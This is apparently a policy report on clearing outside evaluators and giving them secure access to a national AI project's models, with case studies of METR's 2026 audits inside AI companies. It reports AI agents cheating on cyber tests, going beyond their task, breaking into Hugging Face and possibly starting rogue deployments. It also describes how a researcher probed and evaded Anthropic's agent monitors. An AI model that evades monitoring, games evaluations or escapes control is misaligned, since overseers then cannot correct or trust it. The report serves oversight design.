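Even evaluators who worked only inside the project's buildings would need government permission to see classified information. The American system for granting it was built around defence contractors. Approval takes months for an ordinary applicant and sometimes years for an organisation with foreign ties, so the system would be a very poor fit for a small AI evaluator with an international staff and a four-month contract.

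### Sponsor, investigation, decision

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. People can't apply for one themselves; an employer or agency has to request it for a particular job. The employer also needs a matching approval, called a facility clearance. Jones points out in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that federal rules forbid a contractor to apply for its own facility clearance, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it.

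The sponsor has to show that the work requires classified information, usually with a form setting out what the contractor will see and how to protect it. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which draws on contractor interviews and questionnaires, found that officials rarely provide this form before awarding a contract. Some don't know how to sponsor a newcomer or are too busy to try. Sponsorship by a cleared contractor is often quicker, but it gives that contractor a lot of power over the newcomer. An evaluator sponsored by one of the project's developers might later have to judge that developer's model.

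The applicant then completes a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, investigates the answers. Officials called adjudicators decide whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. A foreign relative or past drug use counts against an applicant but does not automatically rule them out.

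Refusals are rare. NISPPAC (2026), the minutes of a committee where officials and contractors discuss these rules, records that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, though that figure excludes people who never found a sponsor. Contractors' staff also have some protection against mistakes. In one year, an independent legal office reviewed 1,024 of the government's written cases against clearance holders and applicants, and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

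The waiting is a bigger problem. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported these official averages for contractors' staff from the committee's September 2026 meeting:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Official reports often give much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts investigations at 60 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret, but these figures cover only that stage and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The new totals are also not comparable with the 227 and 156 days in ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), because the method has changed to averaging all cases.

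All these figures are rough. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that 86 percent of the clearance timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate. According to the job-board article *What DCSA Actually Does*, about a third was off by more than 20 percent. A project planning its first year should probably allow eight months for a Top Secret clearance and expect some cases to take much longer.

### Clearing the employer

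A "facility clearance", despite its name, clears an organisation rather than a building. It makes the organisation eligible to see classified information, but storing any requires separate approval. MITRE found that newcomers often confuse the clearance with the storage approval and assume they must pay for a secure building before they can start.

Jones reports that DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications for facility clearances a year and returns 67 percent as incomplete. DCSA does not publish a processing time. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* explains that after DCSA accepts an application, the organisation's key managers still need their own clearances, and DCSA must assess the organisation and deal with any foreign ownership.

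The foreign-ownership test assesses whether a foreign person or government could influence the organisation enough to put secrets at risk. The organisation has to declare its foreign owners, investors, contracts and income on a form. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it might have foreign board members or depend on a foreign donor. Contractors told MITRE that the latest version of the form takes 138 hours of work on average, and that approval takes another 40 weeks. New organisations with foreign ties can wait up to three years for a facility clearance. These figures come from a fairly small group of companies and specialists, many of whom had reason to complain, and there is no official average to compare them with.

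An organisation with foreign ties can still be cleared. About 3 percent of the roughly 10,000 cleared organisations operate under a "mitigation" agreement, which limits what the foreign owner can see or control. The least restrictive agreement is a board resolution. A company with a controlling foreign parent might have to add American directors approved by the government and get permission before sharing staff or services with that parent.

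DCSA wants to speed this up. Under its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026), the agency aims to vet 90 percent of organisations, including their foreign ties, within 14 days, and to put any mitigation in place within 45 days on average. These targets are for a new computer system that the agency hopes to have fully working by the end of September 2027.

### Need-to-know, compartments and the Energy Department

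Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance can see only the classified information their task requires, and whoever holds the information normally decides what that is. This works well enough for an engineer with a defined job, but an evaluator looking for a danger nobody has noticed can't say in advance which records will reveal it. An auditor checking for secret models would have to request access from the people hiding them. The project would therefore need to define evaluators' and auditors' tasks broadly, for example as covering every model above a certain size.

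A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give access to the most sensitive work. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes protect particular projects, often weapons. Each has its own list of approved people. The agency in charge must approve each new person, brief them and have them sign another secrecy agreement, and it may also require a polygraph test. A national project would probably use similar compartments for its training methods and the uses of its models.

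The Department of Energy has a separate clearance system because a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, governs nuclear weapons information. Its "Q" clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret and its "L" clearance to Secret. An evaluator with a Top Secret clearance from the Department of War would still need the Energy Department's approval to test a model with classified questions about bomb design, though officials could normally reuse the existing background investigation. This system would matter much more if the project grew out of the Genesis Mission or used the national laboratories.

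The Energy Department may also clear contractors somewhat faster. NISPPAC charts for 2025 show 153 and 187 days for its Top Secret cases and about 93 to 110 days for Secret. These figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases, so the advantage over the Department of War is smaller than it looks.

### Where AI evaluators would get stuck

The first difficulty would be timing. The average wait for a Top Secret clearance is twice as long as Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI. If the project signed a four-month contract and sponsored the staff for clearances only after signing, the contract would expire before they could start. A contract lasting several years, under which the project could order individual evaluations, would solve this and give the sponsor a continuing reason to keep people cleared.

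Few evaluators have anywhere to read secret documents. Contractors told the committee that approval of the special rooms needed for the most sensitive material takes 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at one accrediting body. Evaluators could avoid this wait by working on the project's premises. Congress has also authorised a pilot to let small contractors and universities use a service provider's classified systems without building their own.

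Many AI researchers would object more to the limits on what they could publish. Everyone who receives a clearance signs a lifelong promise not to reveal classified information. Agreements for SCI and special access programmes also require people, for life, to submit related writing for government review before they show it to anyone without clearance. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book about Vietnam that he had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets.

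After a year inside the project, a researcher might have to submit even work on open models for review if it used methods similar to the project's. Reviewers could delay a paper for months or remove an embarrassing result along with a secret one. The project could make these terms more tolerable by agreeing in writing which subjects need review, setting a deadline for each decision and allowing an appeal to someone outside the project, though some good researchers would still refuse them.

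A clearance also gives the government power over its holder. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at Krebs' employer, the security company SentinelOne. An evaluator whose income depended on classified work would have reason to fear losing their clearance over an unfavourable report.

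### Foreign nationals and close allies

Only American citizens can hold a full US clearance. Naturalised citizens qualify, and a second nationality does not automatically disqualify someone. A foreign national can sometimes receive a limited access authorisation if they have rare expertise that the work urgently needs and no suitable American is available. The authorisation covers specified information, up to Secret level, that the government is already willing to release to the person's own country. The government must also be able to investigate the past ten years of the person's life.

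The exception could help with a particular problem, such as a weakness in a monitoring system that only one foreign researcher understood. It would be useless for most of the project's core work, because it excludes Top Secret, intelligence and nuclear weapons information.

Close allies could also vet their own evaluators. The United States and Britain have agreements to protect each other's secrets, under which each government vets its own people and vouches for them to the other. A British evaluator would go through British vetting, with a British government body as sponsor. American officials would not repeat the investigation, but they would have to decide what Britain may see. They mark some documents as closed to all foreigners, however thoroughly vetted.

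AISI's temporary loss of access to new American models showed that this decision is political as well as technical. If the project were Belfield's partnership with allies, the members could agree in advance which models and test results they would all share. In a purely American project, British evaluators would probably have to negotiate access each time.

The rules also favour American subsidiaries of companies from a few close allies. Since October 2020, a subsidiary with a British parent and a qualifying mitigation agreement has not needed a special finding that its access to the most sensitive information serves the national interest. It must still pass the foreign-ownership test.

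### What vetting missed in Klaus Fuchs

Relying on an ally's vetting has failed badly before. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic bomb programme in 1941 and became a British citizen in 1942. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he travelled to the United States with the British scientific mission at the end of 1943.

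MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report from the German consul in Bristol that the physicist Klaus Fuchs was a communist. MI5 gave the report little weight because it came from the Nazi authorities, and several later reviews failed to uncover his Soviet contacts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had investigated its scientists. Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. He confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet messages that pointed to him.

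Background checks are good at finding debts, arrests and known associates, but Fuchs spied out of conviction and lived an orderly life. The continuous vetting that has replaced most periodic reinvestigations relies heavily on automated searches of records, so it might well have missed him too. A ban on foreigners would not have kept the secret either, because Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York, independently gave the Soviet Union information about the same bomb.

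Compartments did little to limit what Fuchs learned about the weapon's design. Groves wanted each worker to know only what the job required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss problems across divisions. They could hardly have designed the bomb without those discussions. Compartments between sites worked better. The British mission had almost no part in the work at Hanford, where reactors made the plutonium, and Fuchs knew much less about building those reactors than about the bomb.

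A national AI project could use the same distinction. Evaluators who test for deception need to talk freely to each other and to the staff who monitor the model, but they rarely need to know how the project made its training cheaper. Keeping the training methods in a separate compartment would limit what a spy among the evaluators could steal, and would harm the evaluators' work less than separating them from each other.

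### An evaluator with offices in London and California

Suppose the American project wants help with a Top Secret model from a London nonprofit that tests models for deception and has a small branch in California. A British nonprofit cannot hold a US facility clearance, so the branch must be a separate organisation under American law. If the London parent appoints the branch's board, the branch would also need a mitigation agreement to limit the parent's influence.

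| Member of staff | What they could see | Route | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen in California | Top Secret, plus any compartments the project opens to them | A facility clearance for the branch, then a personal clearance | 17 months |
| The same person on loan to a cleared organisation | The same | A personal clearance through that organisation | 8 months |
| American-British dual citizen in London | The same | A job or loan with a cleared American organisation | 8 months or more, as officials must check years spent abroad |
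| British citizen in London | Whatever Washington releases to Britain | British vetting, sponsored by a body such as AISI | No reliable estimate until Washington decides |
| British or German citizen in California | Specified information up to Secret | A limited access authorisation | Probably more than 6 months, if granted at all |
| Chinese citizen in either office | Nothing classified | Unclassified work, subject to export rules | As soon as the contract allows |

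The 17-month estimate is based on 40 weeks for the foreign-ownership review and another 243 days for staff clearances, which generally have to wait until the organisation has its own clearance. It excludes the time needed to find a sponsor and gather documents. DCSA's new targets would save less time than they appear to, because the branch's managers need clearances too. If the managers' clearances took the usual 243 days and the staff's took another 243 days after that, the total would still be about 16 months.

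Clearance would then divide the organisation. The Californian staff could not tell uncleared colleagues in London what they had found, and might need approval to share employees or services with them. MITRE describes one company that could not deal with its foreign parent for over a year while it waited for its final agreement. If the director in London could not see the evidence, the nonprofit could not honestly endorse the result as its own. The project would gain a few skilled testers but not the organisation's collective judgement.

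The quickest sensible arrangement would be for the evaluator to lend its American staff to a cleared organisation, bring in its British staff through AISI if the US government agreed, and have everyone else build tests and tools on open models. It should apply for its own facility clearance only if it expected years of classified work.

### Three ways round the delay

The government could clear a reserve of experts before any project begins. Once someone has a clearance, moving them to a new job within the Department of War takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A reserve of 100 people would add less than 0.1 percent to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's inventory of more than 152,000 investigations.

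An agency cannot clear a reserve of outsiders just because they might be useful one day, since the rules require a foreseeable need for access. The reserve's members would need real work in the meantime, such as helping CAISI with classified tests a few weeks a year. This would also give them practice with secure systems and show the government which of them could tolerate the restrictions. MITRE recommends that people and organisations remain eligible for five years after their last classified work, which would make a reserve easier to maintain. However, the government would choose the members and might leave out its critics.

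If evaluators are lent to an FFRDC or an agency, their employer does not need to get a facility clearance, go through a foreign-ownership review or find a secure room. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can already borrow staff from universities and many nonprofits for up to two years, and may extend that by two more. The evaluators still have to wait for their own clearances, and even CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for theirs in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

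Lending staff also makes evaluators somewhat less independent. An evaluator on loan takes instructions from the host, and the home organisation might never learn whether the project acted on its employee's advice. It would help if the project did not fund the host, and if borrowed staff had a written right to report findings to someone outside the project.

The third option is to keep part of the work unclassified and protect it by contract. CAISI already runs unclassified tests of unreleased company models, which are commercially secret. A project could treat its older models the same way, giving evaluators access to them under nondisclosure agreements while keeping its newest model and its training methods classified. This could start within weeks and include many foreign researchers. But a contract is a weaker deterrent than criminal law, and evaluators could only infer what the newest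 model is like from the older ones.

The reserve looks like the best of the three for work on the most capable models, because it is the only one that removes the eight-month wait. It has to be set up before the project starts. A government that started without one would depend at first on the few evaluators who already had clearances, and on whatever work it was willing to leave unclassified.

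## How could outsiders test a model without being able to take it?

A cleared evaluator could test the model in several ways without holding a copy of its weights. The project could run the evaluator's tests itself, host the model for the evaluator to question, admit the evaluator to a secured room, or give a small outside team permanent desks. Each option exposes the project more than the one before. Any of them can be combined with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the evaluator's questions can be run on the model without either side reading the other's secrets.

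### Project staff run the tests

The evaluators write the questions, tools and scoring rules, and test them on an open model. The project's security staff check the files for malicious code, its engineers run the test, and the project decides how much of the result to send back. This method suits any test that can run without its author present, such as a set of chemistry questions or a packaged hacking exercise. Little besides the scores can leak, and the project might need only a few days to run a finished test.

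But the evaluators have to trust that staff tested the right model and returned its real answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated one kind of cheating, in which a developer passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In their experiment on 1,500 small classifiers, the auditor's chance of catching this depended mainly on how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could see. Frontier models are very different from these classifiers, but the result suggests that an evaluator who receives only a list of answers would have difficulty noticing a swap.

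*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove which model was tested without revealing the model's details. The hardware could also show that a developer had run the test at regular intervals during training. Until a project has such hardware, it could let one cleared outsider watch the test.

### Outsiders question a hosted model

The project keeps the model on its own server and gives each evaluator a temporary account. Until the account expires, the evaluator can send prompts, read the answers and adjust the next prompt in response. For a classified model, the evaluator would probably have to use a terminal in an approved room, perhaps at a federally funded research and development center.

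Red-teaming works well through an interface, and so do most tests of dangerous skills if the project switches off the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that the interface can also let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools without giving them the model's parameters. For instance, an evaluator could submit training examples and then question the retrained copy.

Outside evaluators may gain a lot from access to even a small part of a model's internals. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to catch lies by four open language models, access to one hidden layer (a single stage of the model's internal processing) was crucial, and deeper access mattered much less. With unfamiliar kinds of lies, more access did not always help, but more computing did. Better detectors might make more use of the other layers. Still, a project that refused full access could offer one layer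 and plenty of computing power, and the tests might suffer less than evaluators fear.

Outsiders who test a model without being able to take it can still leak its answers. These may contain dangerous instructions, someone could use enough of them to train an imitation, and log-probabilities can reveal the model's size and design. Testing can be quick if the tests are ready. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of Anthropic deciding the model was too dangerous to release. A team that had to build new tests would need at least the month or so that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

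### Outsiders visit a secured room

A visitor hands in phones and laptops, meets an escort, and works on a project machine with no outside connection. There the visitor can read training records and test transcripts, interview staff, or examine the model's activations. A security officer checks any notes before the visitor takes them out of the building. Companies already do something similar during mergers. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms" for sensitive documents and "clean teams", whose members may read the documents but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

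Working on site lets evaluators run nearly every test, including those that need white-box access, and most of what leaks is what visitors remember. But it is slow because staff have to approve and load each piece of software, so an evaluator may wait two days for a missing tool. Visits also tend to have a narrow scope. Goyal and colleagues note that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside investigators had six days at the company's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

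### A standing team works on site

For a standing team, the project signs a contract lasting a year or more, waits for clearances, and gives the outsiders desks, accounts and a staff member to handle their requests. The team can follow a model through training, attack the monitoring system repeatedly, and investigate anything odd on the day it appears. This arrangement supports long-running control research better than any other.

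Having outsiders work inside the project also exposes the most information, because people who share a building for a year overhear things, including algorithmic secrets they never asked about. The project could reduce this exposure by having different outsiders examine different parts of its work, so that no single person learned everything. Most of the delay comes at the beginning, because a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months. After that, a new test might start within hours.

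### How a secure enclave works

An enclave depends on a secret number that the manufacturer builds into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip uses this number for signing and creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so the computer's owner can't read what is inside. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything in, each side compares this fingerprint with the software it agreed to, a check called attestation.

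A test has seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they swap fake versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
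5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

The sixth step is difficult because the code may be secret. Under the proposal, each side can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve code it hasn't fully read.

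### What the enclave trials have handled

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic. The model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the files, compute and return the results. Neither side had a real secret to protect, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

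In the 2026 trial, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from a reserve held by the benchmarking group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

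That model ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, or at least 13 such chips, and the largest frontier models are now bigger than that. Linking many enclaves adds a new risk that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how the model works. Encryption slows the computing by less than 5 percent, and legal work and code review took more of the participants' effort.

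Both trials were also limited to sending prompts and collecting answers. They didn't retrain the model, read its activations or let it act as an agent with tools. Enclaves might support all of these eventually, but each would add code for both sides to approve.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, which was proprietary. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own service checked the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them, and in this case Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner.

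The same conflict would be stronger in a national project. The project would own the building and the computers, and its government could perhaps order a domestic chip maker to help. Moving the enclave to a laboratory under a different department would make cheating harder, but the weights would have to leave the project's site, even if only in encrypted form. An enclave would therefore protect the government's model from evaluators better than it would protect the evaluators' questions from a determined government. It could still keep the questions from accidentally entering the training data.

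### Keeping the questions from the builders

Test questions often leak into training data by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the result to a perfect score from a student who glimpsed the exam paper. A builder who knows the questions on a safety test could also train the model to score low on hacking skill, or to behave well only on that test.

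Brundage and colleagues, like the EU Code, would bar developers from viewing, keeping or training on this material without permission. They also suggest that evaluators plant canary data in their tests, meaning distinctive text that appears nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce the text, its developers probably trained it on the test, but they could avoid detection by removing the canary or rewriting the questions. Evaluators should also hold back some questions for each new model and retire any that project staff have read.

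These protections conflict with security. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to catch theft, but a full log would include every question the evaluators asked. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe. A project could probably satisfy both by giving the encrypted logs to a security office that is separate from the people training the model. The office could routinely monitor the volume of traffic and read the logs only if it suspected a leak and had told the evaluators.

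### RUSI's controls and shared framework

Hurel and colleagues match each threat with technical, procedural and contractual controls. This table gives a selection.

| Threat | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves; systems that block exports | Session logs; screening of evaluators | Duty to destroy data |
| Rebuilding the model from what evaluators learn | Access only to the functions a task needs | Review of query patterns | Ban on collecting answers for distillation |
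| Jailbreaks | Retraining only in an isolated environment | Limited period for red-teaming | Agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Access tiers based on clearance or task | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline in hours for reporting dual-use abilities; protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
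| Stolen logins | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
| Forgotten accounts | Automatic expiry | Checklist when work ends | End date for access |

Developers alone are responsible for every technical control, and they share responsibility for nearly all the others with evaluators. This seems right for a national project, since even a well-run nonprofit cannot build the project's isolated systems. The main omission is a set of controls for model manipulation. Isolated retraining fills part of that gap, provided the project deletes the altered copies and checks that none has replaced the original.

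Under the proposed framework for these controls, developers, evaluators and governments would first agree on common terms for levels of access and on which tests need which level. They would then develop shared practices for granting, securing, monitoring and ending access, with more help from cybersecurity specialists. Finally, they would share information about incidents, revise the risk ratings regularly, and keep different countries' rules compatible.

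A single government project could adopt common terms and practices much faster than rival companies could negotiate them. Pooling incident information would be harder, because the project might classify its own. Good-faith researchers would also need more protection than a contract could give them. An evaluator who mishandles a company's secrets might be sued, but mishandling classified information can be a crime, so the project would have to give written authorisation for risky work, such as jailbreaking, before it began.

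### How the results leave

Evaluators would write the full report on the project's machines. Project staff would then have a fixed period to correct factual errors, such as a wrong model version or a misread log, but they should not be able to rewrite conclusions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets out a similar procedure, in which auditors answer requests for changes and then publish. Brundage and colleagues add that the final record should include the developer's objections where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them.

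A classification official would then decide what each group of readers may see. For a company, Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators get the full report, and that other staff and government bodies get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. In a national project, the full report would go to the project's leaders and whatever body oversees them.

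Official reviewers would have good reason to remove training methods, working attack code, prompts that defeat the safeguards, and perhaps the model's name and the dates. They should leave in the verdict, the kind of access the evaluators had, and any tests the evaluators could not complete. Without those details, readers could not tell whether "no dangerous ability found" was the result of three months of work or an afternoon's. A blanket right to redact anything non-public, which OpenAI had in the Hugging Face inquiry, would let a project remove all those details.

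Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration until a standard-setting body exists to settle them. The arbitrator would need a security clearance to read the disputed passage. They would also need a short deadline, because the passage has to stay secret until the decision and delay would favour the project. If the evaluators lost and thought the remaining text misleading, they could refuse to sign the statement that the summary was fair. The threat of refusal would be useful only if people outside the project expected a signature.

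Any restrictions that an audit imposes should stay in force while its findings are under appeal, so that a project can't start using a dangerous model simply by contesting the report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes this rule, with appeals going to a review board that usually hears both sides.

### A cyber test from request to report

Suppose a national project has finished training a model and wants its engineers to use it to write code. An outside team of six, who already have security clearance, must find out whether the model could take over the project's network on its own. The timings and results in this example are invented, and all days are working days.

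On days 1 to 3, the team asks for the model with its safeguards on and off, the ability to retrain a separate copy, the model's full reasoning, and a list of the tools that engineers would give the model. It doesn't ask for the training methods, because it doesn't need them. It also records what result would count as dangerous, so that nobody can change the threshold later. The project chooses a secured room for the tests, because a model that may be good at hacking should not have a network link to an outside office.

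On **days 4 to 10**, the team sets up a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack, which resembles the project's own network. AISI allowed internet access in its July 2026 tests so that agents could download tools. Here the team copies the tools into the range instead, and project staff cut the internet connection. One person from each side then tries to reach the internet from inside the range. Both sides check because Anthropic and Irregular had each misunderstood what the other had done.

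A human expert solves every task before the model attempts it. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, which may have encouraged the behaviour that followed. The team also removes names and other clues from the range. In an earlier experiment, AISI found that an agent in a sandbox could identify the institute by name and infer who was operating it.

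The team runs the tests from day 11 to day 25. A monitor watches each run live and can stop it, which AISI's set-up lacked in July. The team sets a high computing limit for the model, because AISI has found that raising the limit changes the measured capability. With its safeguards off, the model takes over the simulated network in 6 of 20 runs. It first succeeds on day 16, and the team tells the project's security office within the agreed 24 hours.

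The team then reads the transcripts to check for cheating, which AISI has found in all its cyber capability evaluations. In two of the six successes, the model used a password that the team had left in a file by mistake. The team removes the file and repeats those two runs. The model succeeds in one of them, so the corrected result is 5 successes in 20 runs. A retrained copy succeeds in 9 of 20.

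The team spends days 26 to 33 on its report. In the draft, it concludes that the model can sometimes take over a network like the project's without help. It advises the project to let engineers use the model only without administrator passwords and under live monitoring. Project staff get five days to respond, and they argue that one of the model's successes depended on a tool they don't plan to allow. The team keeps the result because those plans could change, but prints the objection beside it. The project's leaders receive the full report on day 33.

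**Release (days 34 to 38).** A classification official prepares a version of the team's report for other agencies, removing the attack method and the model's name. The official also strikes a sentence saying the team had no time to test the project's newest coding tools. The team objects, and an arbitrator restores the sentence because it describes a limit of the test and reveals nothing secret about the model. The project closes the team's accounts and deletes the retrained copy of the model.

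The whole process takes 38 working days, or just under eight weeks, but the project gets a warning after little more than three weeks and the full findings after less than seven. The verdict applies only to this version of the model with these tools. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when an assumption behind them changes, so if the project retrained the model or gave it new permissions, the team would have to repeat at least the most important runs.

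### The least exposing arrangement for each job

| Job | Least exposing arrangement | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation with a fixed test | Project staff run it while one outsider watches | Without a witness, nobody outside can confirm which model took the test |
| Evaluation with secret questions | An enclave, for a model small enough to fit | Staff who run the test can read the questions |
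| Evaluation to show that a skill is absent | A hosted model that evaluators can retrain, or a secured room for hacking skills | Evaluators must change their approach after each failure |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | A hosted model | Attackers need to see each answer before the next attempt |
| Evaluation for deception | A secured room, or a hosted model that shows some activations | Answers alone may hide what the model has recognised |
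| Audit of safety and security practices | A secured room, with staff interviews and original records | The auditor is checking the people who would otherwise supply the evidence |
| Control research on new methods | No access; open models are enough | Does not apply |
| Control research on the project's own monitors | A secured room for one exercise, or a standing team for continuing work | Researchers need the monitor's code, its logs and repeated attempts |

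The project could meet most of these needs with hosted access and a secured room, both of which it could build with existing technology. It would need a standing team mainly for control research and for testing models during training. Enclaves are worth developing to keep test questions secret from the builders, but a project starting now could not rely on one for its largest model. It would instead have to use separate staff, encrypted logs and a supply of unused questions.

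## What happened when outsiders worked inside AI companies?

METR evaluators carried out four examinations inside frontier AI companies in 2026, two of them with help from Redwood Research. These examinations are the best available evidence of how outsiders might fare in a secured room or on a standing team at a national project, although in each case the company decided whether to let the evaluators in. The table gives the month in which METR published each result.

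| Case | People and time | What they could use | Main limit | Company's say over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring (March) | One person, three weeks | Internal systems and information; staff to answer questions | Covered only some of the monitoring and security systems | The full report stayed private; METR published the main findings in May |
| *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies (May) | A METR team, one month's assessment window | The most capable internal models; unpublished facts about their use | Any company could leave without the public knowing | Could remove its own secrets but not veto the report |
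| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI (August) | Three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts; the agents' messages to each other; talks with nine researchers | Seven questions, fixed dates, no use of the main model | Could remove almost anything non-public |
| OpenAI's monitoring (October) | Two people, three weeks | Internal code and documents; about a dozen interviews | Covered the system only as it stood by 21 July | Removed details of at least one weakness |

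### One researcher against Anthropic's monitors

In early 2026 an Anthropic employee proposed that METR test the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing it. According to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026), Rein's job was to imagine that he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to run AI agents in secret.

Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and suspected the system had at least 5 to 20 basic ones. He still thought the monitoring would very likely catch a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, because it would probably detect one of the model's attacks even if it missed others. According to METR, none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

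A human tester was better able to evade monitoring than the models of that time. Rein could study how the monitoring worked, while the agents usually knew little about it. He could also plan in private. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) notes that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes, as they read a model's reasoning. To compare human and model judgment, Rein collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting round the safeguards and asked models to tell them apart. The best model was right 59 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A human researcher scored about 90 percent, though on only 12 of the questions.

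Rein warned that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents lacking information about it. That protection would disappear if a company trained a model on the relevant code or let the model read it. A national project could soon have this problem if it used its model to write its security software.

Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted copy. METR as an organisation therefore knew less about the work than its own employee did. This gap would be normal in a classified project, and it makes an evaluator's mistakes hard for colleagues to catch.

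### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's access included the models' full reasoning and details of how each company monitored its agents. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment in February and March, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

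METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public one. No company had the right to approve the public report, although some had held approval rights under earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

Until a company approved the release of its information, it could drop out silently. Four companies took part to the end, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth started and left when it saw what the findings were likely to be.

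METR says that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a government choosing a developer for a national project would want those comparisons.

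The report begins with a redaction summary statement, which METR also used in August. In it, METR says that the companies removed nothing "important to our conclusions" except where the text notes otherwise. If a company removed something important and would not agree on how to describe the gap, METR could qualify the statement to warn readers.

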